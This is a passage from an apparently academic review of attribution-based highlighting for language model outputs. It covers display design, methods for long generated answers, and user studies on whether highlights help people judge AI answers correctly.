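A display with a single highlight colour cannot show whether a word counted for or against the answer. "Title" has a negative average score, the largest in the table in absolute value. If a program highlights the words with the highest signed scores, it leaves out "Title", and the reader never learns that the word counted against the answer. If it ranks words by absolute value instead, it highlights "Title", and the reader will probably take the word as support.

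A second colour solves this problem. Tan and colleagues use red for words that favour the model's wrong token and blue for words that favour the correction. Users would still need a legend, because red doesn't by itself suggest support.

The display also depends on which score gets the strongest colour. Suppose the marker that opens the text scores 20 and the two highest-scoring words score 2 and 1. If the marker gets the strongest colour, the words get 10 and 5 per cent of full colour, and the page looks almost blank. Leaving the marker out of the scaling, as Tan and colleagues do, would raise the words to 100 and 50 per cent, but the colours would no longer show that the marker received 20 of the 23 units.

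Scaling each map to its own highest word also prevents readers from comparing scores across maps, because a top word that scores 0.2 gets the same colour as one that scores 20. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed scale instead, with teal for support and coral for opposition. Its colours reach full strength at a score of 2.5, which corresponds to making the response about 12 times as likely, so higher scores look the same as 2.5.

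### Why long answers are harder

BERT's answer needed only two maps because BERT selects a span of existing text. A model that writes text makes a separate prediction for every token, and each prediction has its own map. With a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer, these maps contain 100,000 scores for the prompt and 19,900 for the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones.

The usual solution is to explain a single number for the whole answer. Pramanik et al. and Liang et al. both use the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives the answer's tokens. Liang et al. keep the response fixed and compare its total for the real prompt with its total when end-of-sequence markers replace the words to be explained. They divide the difference among those words. A positive score means that the word made this particular response more likely.

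Summing scores over a whole response can hide what influenced the part a user cares about. If one token out of 200 states the answer and the rest explain it, words that mainly influenced the phrasing may score higher than words that decided the answer. Liang and colleagues' method can also explain a chosen part of the response, such as the final answer. But when a model writes out its reasoning first, that part may depend mostly on that reasoning.

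*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) includes a question that asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The prompt names the director as Martha Coolidge, so the answer is 4, for "arth". If a model first writes "The director is Martha" and later writes "4", the "4" may depend almost entirely on the model's own "Martha". A map that shows only direct influence from the prompt would then give the prompt's "Martha" little credit.

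Their remedy, called CAGE, traces influence back through the generated text. It computes a map for each generated token or sentence over everything before it, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt. For example, suppose "4" gets 0.9 of its score from the generated "Martha" and 0.1 from "letters" in the prompt. If the generated "Martha" gets 0.8 from "Martha" in the prompt and 0.2 from "Heskin", an actress's name, the results are:

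| Prompt word | Direct influence only | Including influence through the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Martha | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Heskin | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| letters | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A display of direct influence would highlight only "letters". The second column shows much better where the answer came from, but it cannot show evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because multiplying them along paths flips the signs and makes the totals unstable. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

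Researchers tested CAGE with five attribution methods, including IG, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE improved every method on removal tests, though the choice of method often mattered more. For multi-step questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CAGE lowered IG's score from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better). A method that removes one sentence at a time scored 0.341 without CAGE and 0.307 with it.

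They also measured the proportion of sentences needed for a maths problem that received a roughly equal share of the attribution. For IG, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smallest Llama model and from 0.38 to 0.41 on the smaller Qwen model, but lowered it slightly on the other two models.

Making a separate map for every token also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces FlashTrace, which scores a span of the response at once and then traces the important parts of the reasoning back to their own sources. It ran more than 130 times faster than earlier methods, and a single step back through the reasoning made its scores more faithful. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) similarly traces direct and indirect influence in models that answer questions about images.

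Liang and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP and FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B. In one set of tasks, the model had to retrieve facts hidden among distracting text, and they measured how much of the relevant text was among the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens.

| Method | Relevant text found, 2 facts | Relevant text found, 8 facts |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 21% | 8% |
| FlashTrace | 46% | 8% |
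| DeltaTrace | 67% | 14% |

Part of the drop may have occurred because the same number of tokens had to cover more evidence. A user would still miss most of that evidence if the screen highlighted only those tokens. AttnLRP did much better on questions that combine facts from several sentences. When Liang and colleagues ranked whole sentences and kept up to 30 per cent of the passage, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 42 of 48 questions and DeltaTrace in 41.

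### Highlighting phrases and sentences instead of words

Many methods for long texts score sentences or phrases, which produces fewer and less scattered highlights. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence across the turns of a conversation, scores sentences partly because attention often spikes on punctuation and common words. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) also recommends sentences for analyzing reasoning. It found that a few sentences, typically those where the model plans or backtracks, disproportionately influence what follows.

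A sentence's score depends on how the program combines the scores of its tokens. If three tokens score 3, −3 and 1, the signed sum is 1, the sum of the positive scores is 4, and the sum of the absolute values is 7, so the same sentence could look unimportant or decisive. Liang and colleagues used positive scores to rank sentences. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies IG to segments of reasoning and uses absolute values, because a wrong turn may have a negative score and still help the model find the solution. It separately measures how consistently the scores within a segment are positive or negative. A display that showed only the strength of the scores would lose that information.

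*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which scores whole units of text by removing them and measuring how the output changes, rather than by adding up token scores. It starts with large units, such as paragraphs or sentences, and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. In one example, the model is asked where Beyoncé was born. The passage has one sentence about her career and another that begins "Born and raised in Houston". Without the second sentence, the model answers that the information is not in the context, so MExGen examines that sentence in more detail.

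Scoring sentences first, and then only the phrases in the top sentence, takes much less computation than scoring every word. For a 150-word passage with six sentences, it takes six runs to score the sentences and, if the top sentence has five phrases, five more to score those. Scoring every word would take 150 runs. However, this method can miss an important word if its sentence has a low score, for instance because the same fact appears elsewhere.

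MExGen also lets developers exclude punctuation, prompt templates and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). This keeps the display focused on the passage but can hide the cause of an answer. If a system prompt limits answers to one sentence, no highlight in the passage will show why an answer omits a qualification.

### Both methods need the model's weights

IG needs gradients at points between the baseline and the real input, and LRP needs the weights and activations of every layer. Users of closed commercial models can only submit and receive text, so they cannot run either method. The provider could run them and display the maps, but users could not check the scores. Running IG on an open model with the same prompt would explain only the open model's output, even if both models gave the same answer.

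MExGen averages the log-probabilities of the original answer's tokens if the model's probabilities are available. If only text is available, it measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity measures gave scores close to those based on probabilities. They also found that MExGen was more faithful than asking a model to rank the parts of its context by importance.

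*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, another method that does not need the model's weights. It estimates how each step of a model's written reasoning affects later steps. It needs log-probabilities and the full reasoning text, so it would not work where a provider withholds either.

### How people read the colours

Even if a display preserved every score, people might not read the colours as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 50 crowdworkers in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Each saw 150 short sentences from reviews, with words shaded in red, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model". The colours were random, so how strongly a word was shaded was unrelated to its length or other properties of the text. If people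 had read only the colours, those properties would not have affected their ratings.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the highlights, but other factors mattered too. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ones, which suggests that people mixed their own view of what mattered with what the colours showed. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why it would be important.

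Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who saw German sentences and were told that the model was checking facts. A third experiment, with 60 participants, used IG scores for a sentiment model in place of random colours. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings of highlighted text.

| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, IG scores |
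|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position in the series of sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |

Only the effect of word length appeared in all three experiments. The IG experiment had about 3,000 ratings of ordinary highlights, compared with 7,500 in the first, so it may have missed some smaller effects.

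The third experiment also tested two corrections. One replaced the shading with a bar chart above the words, with bars of equal width, which removed the effect of word length. The other used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made their colours lighter or darker to compensate. This removed the change in ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion related to word length that was just as strong. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. For example, people shown bar charts still judged a word partly by its rank within the sentence.

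Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret a highlighted word. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) examined whether the colour of one word changed the rating of the next, as the colour of "New" might change the rating of "York". They asked 100 participants to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP scores for a fact-checking model for the other 36.

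When the colours were random, a brighter word on the left made a moderately coloured word seem more important if the two formed a phrase. If they did not form a phrase, a brighter neighbour on either side made the word seem less important. When the colours showed SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Some of the effects with random colours only just reached statistical significance, so the finding that neighbours matter is better supported than the direction of their effects. The experiment also confirmed the earlier effect of word length.

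Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should keep giving each word its own score. Giving "New York" one score and one colour would remove the influence of "New" on "York", though neighbouring phrases might still affect each other. They did not test this or any other correction. Both studies measured how people read the colours, but neither measured whether the colours helped people judge an answer.

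## Do the highlights help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Pafla and colleagues had people judge a language model's answers with and without highlights from IG and conservative LRP. Neither method had a statistically significant effect on how often people judged correctly, and people found both less helpful than highlights made by other people. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Larger studies of other kinds of highlighting also found little overall improvement in people's judgements, though highlights helped with some other tasks, such as finding faults in a model.

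### How people explain their own answers

Pafla and colleagues first collected explanations from 40 people on the recruitment site Prolific to compare with the machine maps. Each person answered four SQuAD questions and, for each one, was randomly assigned to explain their answer either in writing or by highlighting words in the passage. This produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations. About 88 per cent of the answers were correct.

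Most of the written explanations (60) copied or paraphrased the passage. Nine defended a misreading, seven were poor attempts, and only six clarified something or contrasted the answer with an alternative. In one of these six, the question asked for the highest annual fee for non-boarding pupils at British public schools. The participant answered £21,000 and ruled out the £27,000 in the same sentence because it was for boarders.

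The human highlights overlapped little with the machine maps. The overlap measure was the average of 1 − |x − y| over the words a person had highlighted, where x is 1 and y is the machine's score for the word. If no score exceeds 1, this equals the average machine score of those words.

| Method | Overlap when the person and BERT were both right or both wrong | Overlap when only one was right |
|---|---|---|
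| IG | 23.7% | 20.8% |
| Conservative LRP | 21.6% | 15.9% |

These figures use the scores of all the words. With only the top 15 words, which is what participants in the main experiment saw, conservative LRP overlapped more with the human highlights than IG did. The measure also ignores words that people left unmarked, so highlighting irrelevant words doesn't lower a map's score.

### The main experiment

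Another 136 people each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. For each one, they saw a question, a passage of 125 to 175 words, the answer and usually an explanation, and said whether the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues told them that all the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them, and did not mention that half the answers were wrong. Participants got a 50p bonus if they judged all eight correctly, and got no feedback during the task.

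Each person took part in one of nine conditions. Five of these compared types of highlighting on the same set of questions. The machine-generated highlights were computed from a BERT model with about 335 million parameters. In the "answer only" condition, the screen highlighted just the AI's answer in the passage. The human highlights were shown with the answers of the people who made them, so the wrong answers in that condition may have differed from BERT's.

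| Highlighting | Correct judgements | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
| None | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Human | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| Answer only | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |

A chi-squared test of these five rows gave 5.08, with p = .28. If highlighting had no effect, differences at least this large would occur in about 28 per cent of such experiments. IG users made only two more correct judgements than people who saw no highlighting.

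The other four conditions tested written explanations on a different, slightly harder set of questions. Participants judged 92 of 120 answers correctly with explanations from the earlier participants, 81 with explanations from ChatGPT, 81 with extracts from the passage and 87 with no explanation. These differences were not significant either (p = .33). ChatGPT's instructions were to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

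Participants' accuracy depended much more on whether the answer was right than on the type of explanation. Across all nine conditions, they correctly judged 515 of 544 right answers (95 per cent) but only 283 of 544 wrong ones (52 per cent). The counts for each condition combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether any type of highlighting led participants to accept fewer wrong answers.

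### Which highlights people preferred

After each answer, participants rated the explanation's helpfulness and quality on five-point scales. The table compares the two machine methods with human highlights and answer-only highlighting.

| Measure | IG | Conservative LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Lower | Lower |
| Quality, when the answer was right | Lower | No significant difference |
| Quality, when the answer was wrong | No significant difference | No significant difference |
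| Time per answer | Longer | No significant difference |

Human highlights scored an average of 1.2 points higher than IG for helpfulness, a large difference. Overall trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between types of highlighting, but participants rated these only once, at the end, so there was far less data to test.

None of these measures showed a significant difference between human highlights and answer-only highlighting. A program can highlight the answer by searching the passage for it, without computing any attribution. Participants may therefore have valued seeing where the answer came from more than learning how BERT chose it.

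People did not judge answers more accurately with the highlights they preferred. IG users scored well, though the scores do not establish that they did better than anyone else. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful highlights made IG users check the passage more carefully.

### What the experiment could have missed

The small sample is the most important limitation. Each condition had 15 or 16 people. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives these 95 per cent ranges for the difference from no highlighting:

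| Highlighting | Difference in share correct | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| IG | +2 points | −8 to +12 points |
| Conservative LRP | −7 points | −17 to +4 points |

The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements and a careful reader is likely to get several right. Even if the judgements were independent, highlighting would have to raise accuracy by about 13 points for an experiment of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Pafla and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which explanations changed performance by as little as 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment with one score per person would need about 3,200 people in each condition to detect an effect that small.

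The short passages could also have hidden a benefit. Most people can read 150 words in under a minute, so highlights save them little work. Highlights might save much more work in a long contract, if they mark the relevant part.

Participants also had little chance to learn to use the maps. They saw at most eight, and received no training in reading them and no feedback on their judgements. Someone who used the same system every day might learn which patterns tend to accompany its mistakes.

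The 50 per cent error rate affects the result in a less obvious way. Suppose that highlights make people more willing to accept any answer, so that they accept 95 per cent of right answers instead of 90, and 55 per cent of wrong answers instead of 45. Their overall accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right:

| AI accuracy | Correct judgements without highlights | Correct judgements with highlights |
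|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 90.0% |

The same highlights lower people's accuracy with the first AI and raise it with the second. But a person who accepted every answer from the second AI would also be right 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises with the second AI because people accept more answers, although they become worse at spotting wrong ones. An experiment with a more accurate AI could therefore find that highlights improve accuracy even if they don't reduce over-reliance.

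BERT's age limits how widely the results apply, but is no particular reason to think the highlights have a benefit that the study missed. Unlike BERT, current models write their own answers, which may go beyond the supplied text, so readers may not be able to check the answers against that text. The study also tested the five highlighting conditions on only eight questions, and the methods might have ranked differently on others.

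### Larger studies of people judging with AI help

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people, about 100 per condition. In two of the three tasks, participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Some got advice from a RoBERTa model that was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, about as often as people working alone. Everyone who got advice saw the model's confidence, and some also saw highlights from LIME, which scores words by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of a single text.

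On beer reviews, participants were right 82 per cent of the time without help, 89 per cent with the model's advice and confidence, and 88 per cent when highlights supported the advice. The advice improved accuracy, but the highlights did not measurably improve it further. When the model was wrong, highlights lowered accuracy on beer reviews but raised it by about 5 percentage points on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less. Participants in this study got feedback after every review, which gave them a chance to learn that participants in the BERT experiment did not have.

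One of their displays resembles a contrastive explanation. It highlighted evidence for "positive" and "negative" in different colours, without subtracting one set of scores from the other. In a pilot study, participants over-relied on the model less with this display than with highlights for the recommended label alone. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays. Another version showed evidence for both labels only when the model's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

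Highlights can also save time. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, to mark key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. With these highlights, people checked an answer in 47 seconds instead of 62, and those under time pressure were better at recognising right answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it.

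The models generated these highlights as part of their output, so the highlights are not attributions, and a model could mark a fact that had no influence on its answer. The highlights do make some omissions easier to see. One maths problem stated that b, c and d were all zero. An ordinary response did not use this condition and got the wrong answer, while the highlighted response marked and used it. A reader can look for each marked condition in the answer, which IG and LRP maps of the question alone do not allow.

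Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged an AI's suggested finding for each of 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a common method for images. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

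Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants scored 6.2 percentage points lower with written explanations alone than with maps alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Yet on average they ranked written explanations highest and maps lowest, below no explanation. In the 308-participant chatbot experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on wrong answers when the written explanations contradicted themselves.

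Three radiologists rated each X-ray explanation for factual correctness. Explanations helped when good ones came with right advice from the AI and poor ones with wrong advice. In those cases, a map and a written explanation together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When good explanations came with wrong advice or poor ones with right advice, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. These effects can cancel out in an average, which may be why so many studies find no difference. Clinicians could not choose to see only the helpful explanations, because they would already need to know whether the AI was right.

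### Tasks in which highlights helped

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared results with and without explanations, 26 found some benefit, 33 found no effect on some measure or in some condition, and 14 found some harm. One study could count in all three groups. The counts do not show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

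| Task | Did saliency maps help? |
|---|---|
| Finding a model's biases or bugs | Usually |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart | Yes, when people saw the maps during training |
| Understanding why a model confuses similar classes | No |
| Classifying everyday images | No convincing evidence |
| Classifying medical images | Usually not |

Müller explains this pattern by noting that a map shows where a model's evidence is, but not how the model used it. The location is mainly what a person needs to find out whether a classifier relies on a caption instead of the object in a photograph. But to decide whether BERT's answer about Genghis Khan is right, a reader has to understand what the sentence about Ögedei means, and highlighting the sentence does not explain it.

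In tasks about the AI itself, maps tended to help most when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right. Checking an answer is more like the image tasks, because the user wants to know whether the answer is right. If text works the same way, highlights would help least with the wrong answers that users most need to catch.

The choice of method mattered in some of these studies. In one, participants could tell whether a classifier had relied on an artefact in its data when they saw Grad-CAM maps, but did no better than chance with IG maps. In another, people estimated ages from photographs equally well with normal and deliberately distorted maps, so they may have made little use of what the maps showed.

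For text, the clearest benefits have also come from investigating models, as Tan and colleagues did with benchmark failures. Participants in the study of *CafGa*, a tool that lets users group words before scoring them, said it improved their understanding of the language model, though novices found it harder to use. This was their own assessment, and the ratings in the BERT experiment show that people can find highlights helpful without judging answers any better.

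In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether IG maps teach people how a model behaves. A BERT model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 60 per cent for people. Participants first guessed how the model would classify a review. They then edited the review to make the model less confident, without changing the experience it described, and saw how the model responded to each edit. During practice, they saw important words highlighted after each guess, but the test had no highlights.

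People who had practised with IG maps predicted the model's output correctly 56.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 57.1 per cent for those who had practised without highlights. IG helped with editing, but only while the maps were visible. The table shows how often participants reversed the model's verdict.

| Help during practice | Verdicts reversed in practice | Verdicts reversed in the test |
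|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| IG highlights | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a simpler model | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Highlights from a simpler model, plus a word list | 40.6% | 31.6% |

The simpler model was a linear classifier Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT, and the list contained the 20 words the classifier associated most strongly with each verdict. Only the group with this list did significantly better than the group without help at reversing verdicts in the test. The list showed patterns in BERT's verdicts across thousands of reviews, while each IG map covered one review. Participants who had seen 20 IG maps apparently could not work out those patterns for themselves.

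## Why might a less helpful explanation lead people to check more carefully?

People who saw IG highlights judged the most answers correctly (80.8 per cent) but gave those highlights the lowest ratings, about 3 out of 5 for helpfulness. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the unhelpful highlights made people examine the answers more closely. This could also explain why IG users took longer than people who saw human or answer-only highlights. If the highlights had seemed more helpful, people might have accepted more of the wrong answers.

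The results for conservative LRP do not fit this idea well. People also found its highlights less helpful than human ones, but they judged only 72.5 per cent of answers correctly. The idea can be right only if people don't start checking until highlights are as unhelpful as those from IG.

The evidence about time is also incomplete because the statistical test left out the people who saw no highlights. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether IG highlights slowed people down or human and answer-only highlights sped them up.

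### Other explanations of the IG result

Chance could account for the whole pattern. Suppose highlighting made no difference and everyone's true accuracy was 75 per cent. With about 120 judgements in each of five conditions, the best and worst conditions would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average. The actual gap, between IG and answer-only highlighting, was 9.2 points.

Another possibility is that people ignored the IG highlights. Readers who couldn't make sense of the scattered highlighted words could read the passage instead, as people without highlights had to. This would explain why IG users made only two more correct judgements than people without highlights.

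The better-looking highlights may have made people less careful, rather than IG making them more careful. Human and answer-only highlights direct readers to a plausible phrase, and a reader who finds the answer there may stop reading.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful highlights prompt checking | Higher with IG than with no highlights | Longer with IG than with no highlights |
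| People ignore unhelpful highlights | Same with IG as with no highlights | About the same, plus any time spent puzzling over the map |
| Better-looking highlights make people less careful | Lower with human or answer-only highlights than with no highlights | Shorter with human or answer-only highlights than with no highlights |
| Chance | No difference in a larger experiment | No prediction |

Only the first explanation requires IG users to do better than people without highlights, and the experiment provides almost no evidence that they did. The next two explanations are compatible, and together they fit the order of the results best. IG users and people without highlights were right 80 per cent of the time (192 of 240 judgements), compared with 72 per cent for the other three groups (265 of 368). A simple test of this gap gives p ≈ .03. But anyone who groups the conditions this way has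 already seen which ones did well, and the test of all five conditions gave p = .28.

The totals also put a lower limit on how many wrong answers each group caught. IG users made 23 mistakes, so even if every mistake was accepting a wrong answer, they rejected 37 of 60 wrong answers, or 62 per cent. The same calculation gives at least 58 per cent for people without highlights. Both figures are above the 52 per cent average for the whole experiment, so people without highlights seem to have done nearly as well as IG users.

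Extra time is weak evidence of careful checking. When Pafla and colleagues asked their first group of participants to answer the questions themselves, those who took longer over a question were slightly less likely to get it right. People may take longer because they are careful or because they are confused. IG users may have spent the extra time trying to make sense of the highlights.

A better test would include a map with randomly shuffled highlights. If unhelpfulness itself makes people check more carefully, they should reject more wrong answers with shuffled highlights than with none. The test would need separate results for right and wrong answers, because people who merely become more suspicious will also reject more right answers.

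### Explanation confirmation bias

To explain why better-looking highlights would make people less careful, Pafla and colleagues propose a mechanism they call explanation confirmation bias, in which people judge an explanation by whether it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. The researchers noticed this in their own reactions before the experiment. They considered a map a good explanation when it marked the words they expected, and felt disappointed and frustrated when it did not.

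A reader of the Genghis Khan passage who thinks "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" is right would expect to see "posthumously declared" highlighted, and the conservative LRP map did highlight it. The reader may take this match as independent confirmation and move on. But the match does not make the answer more likely to be right, since BERT and the reader may have made the same mistake. A reader who sees highlights in unexpected places gets no such reassurance and may go back to the passage.

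The main evidence for this bias is that people rated human highlights above IG highlights when the answer was right, but not when it was wrong. Pafla and colleagues infer that people agreed on which words should support a right answer and preferred highlights that marked those words. However, the human highlights may simply have been more useful, because they marked the sentence readers needed.

The accuracy results are consistent with the bias. With 15 highlighted words, conservative LRP overlapped more with human highlights than IG did, and people who saw its maps were less accurate. But the experiment did not measure what each participant expected to see. In a direct test, participants would first mark the words they consider important, then see maps that match their choices to different degrees while the answer stays the same.

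People can also accept wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the highlights. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) discuss two related tendencies in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias means favouring information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias means assuming that a machine's solution is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. Someone with a strong automation bias might accept BERT's answer without looking at the map.

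### Why less trusting participants did better

Participants who trusted the AI less tended to judge its answers more accurately. Among the 106 people who saw some kind of explanation, accuracy correlated at −0.38 with trust in the AI, −0.26 with ratings of helpfulness and −0.25 with satisfaction. Trust therefore accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and helpfulness and satisfaction for 6 or 7 per cent each. Pafla and colleagues suggest that trust and seemingly helpful explanations could encourage over-reliance.

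These correlations do not show that trust caused the mistakes, because people rated their trust and satisfaction after judging all eight answers. Someone who had found four wrong answers had good reason to distrust the AI, so judging the answers accurately could have lowered trust.

The ratings of helpfulness have a similar problem, because people gave them after judging each answer. Suppose two people judge eight answers, four of which are wrong, and rate an explanation 4 if they accept the answer and 2 if they reject it. One accepts all eight answers, so their average rating is 4 and they are right half the time. The other rejects only the four wrong answers, so their average rating is 3 and they are always right. The person who gave lower ratings was more accurate, even though the explanations had no effect on how carefully either person checked.

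Differences between people could also produce the correlations. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Those who trusted the AI more did worse when its advice was wrong, as in the BERT experiment. But people who said they would like to use the system frequently also did worse at identifying the ingredient to replace when the advice was right. Over-reliance cannot explain that, since following right advice leads to the right choice. People who liked the system may have put in less effort or been less skilled at the task.

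The correlation might also shrink or even reverse with a more accurate AI, because distrust helps users more when half the answers are wrong.

### When does scepticism pay?

If a model gives wrong answers at a rate e, a person's accuracy is

(1 − e) × (share of right answers accepted) + e × (share of wrong answers rejected).

Participants in the BERT experiment accepted 94.7 per cent of right answers and rejected 52.0 per cent of wrong ones. A hypothetical sceptic who checks more closely might accept 85 per cent of right answers and reject 75 per cent of wrong ones. A second hypothetical person could accept the same share of right answers as the sceptic without checking any better than the participants, by rejecting at random about a tenth of the answers the participants would have accepted. This person would reject 57 per cent of wrong answers.

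| AI error rate | Participants | Sceptic | Random doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| 30% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The sceptic does better than the participants when half the answers are wrong, about as well when 30 per cent are wrong, and much worse when 5 per cent are wrong. The random doubter does worse than the participants at every error rate in the table. To raise accuracy, unhelpful highlights would therefore have to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

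The example assumes that people behave the same way whatever the error rate, but someone who rarely found a mistake would probably become less sceptical over time. It also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally serious. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the sceptic rejects about 9.2 more right answers out of every 100 answers than the participants do, and catches about 1.1 more wrong ones. That would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a drug dose but is unlikely to be true of a quiz question.

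### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues tested a more direct way to increase scrutiny. Their 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These requirements were "cognitive forcing functions", meant to interrupt quick, habitual decisions. Both groups got the same kind of explanation, so any extra scrutiny came from how the system presented its advice and not from a worse explanation.

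| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that it lowered accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain when the AI was wrong. People also found these designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, forcing significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

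### Showing arguments for both answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether difficult claims were true, with 16 people in each of five conditions. Some saw a single explanation in which ChatGPT argued for its own verdict, which was wrong for 22 per cent of the claims. Others saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. The paper calls these pairs "contrastive explanations", but they are written arguments, unrelated to the difference between two logits.

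The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation for the claim had the right verdict.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

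Compared with a single explanation, arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when that explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. At these rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the single explanation were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, nearly twice ChatGPT's error rate. ChatGPT could often write a convincing argument for the wrong side. In one case, it supported a false claim by saying that a baseball manager ranked third for wins, although the other argument correctly ranked him fifth.

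Si and colleagues also found that taking longer did not generally lead to better judgements. Across all conditions, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10. Among people who saw a single explanation it was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to do worse. People spent about as long on right explanations as on wrong ones. This is another reason not to treat IG users' longer times as evidence of better checking.

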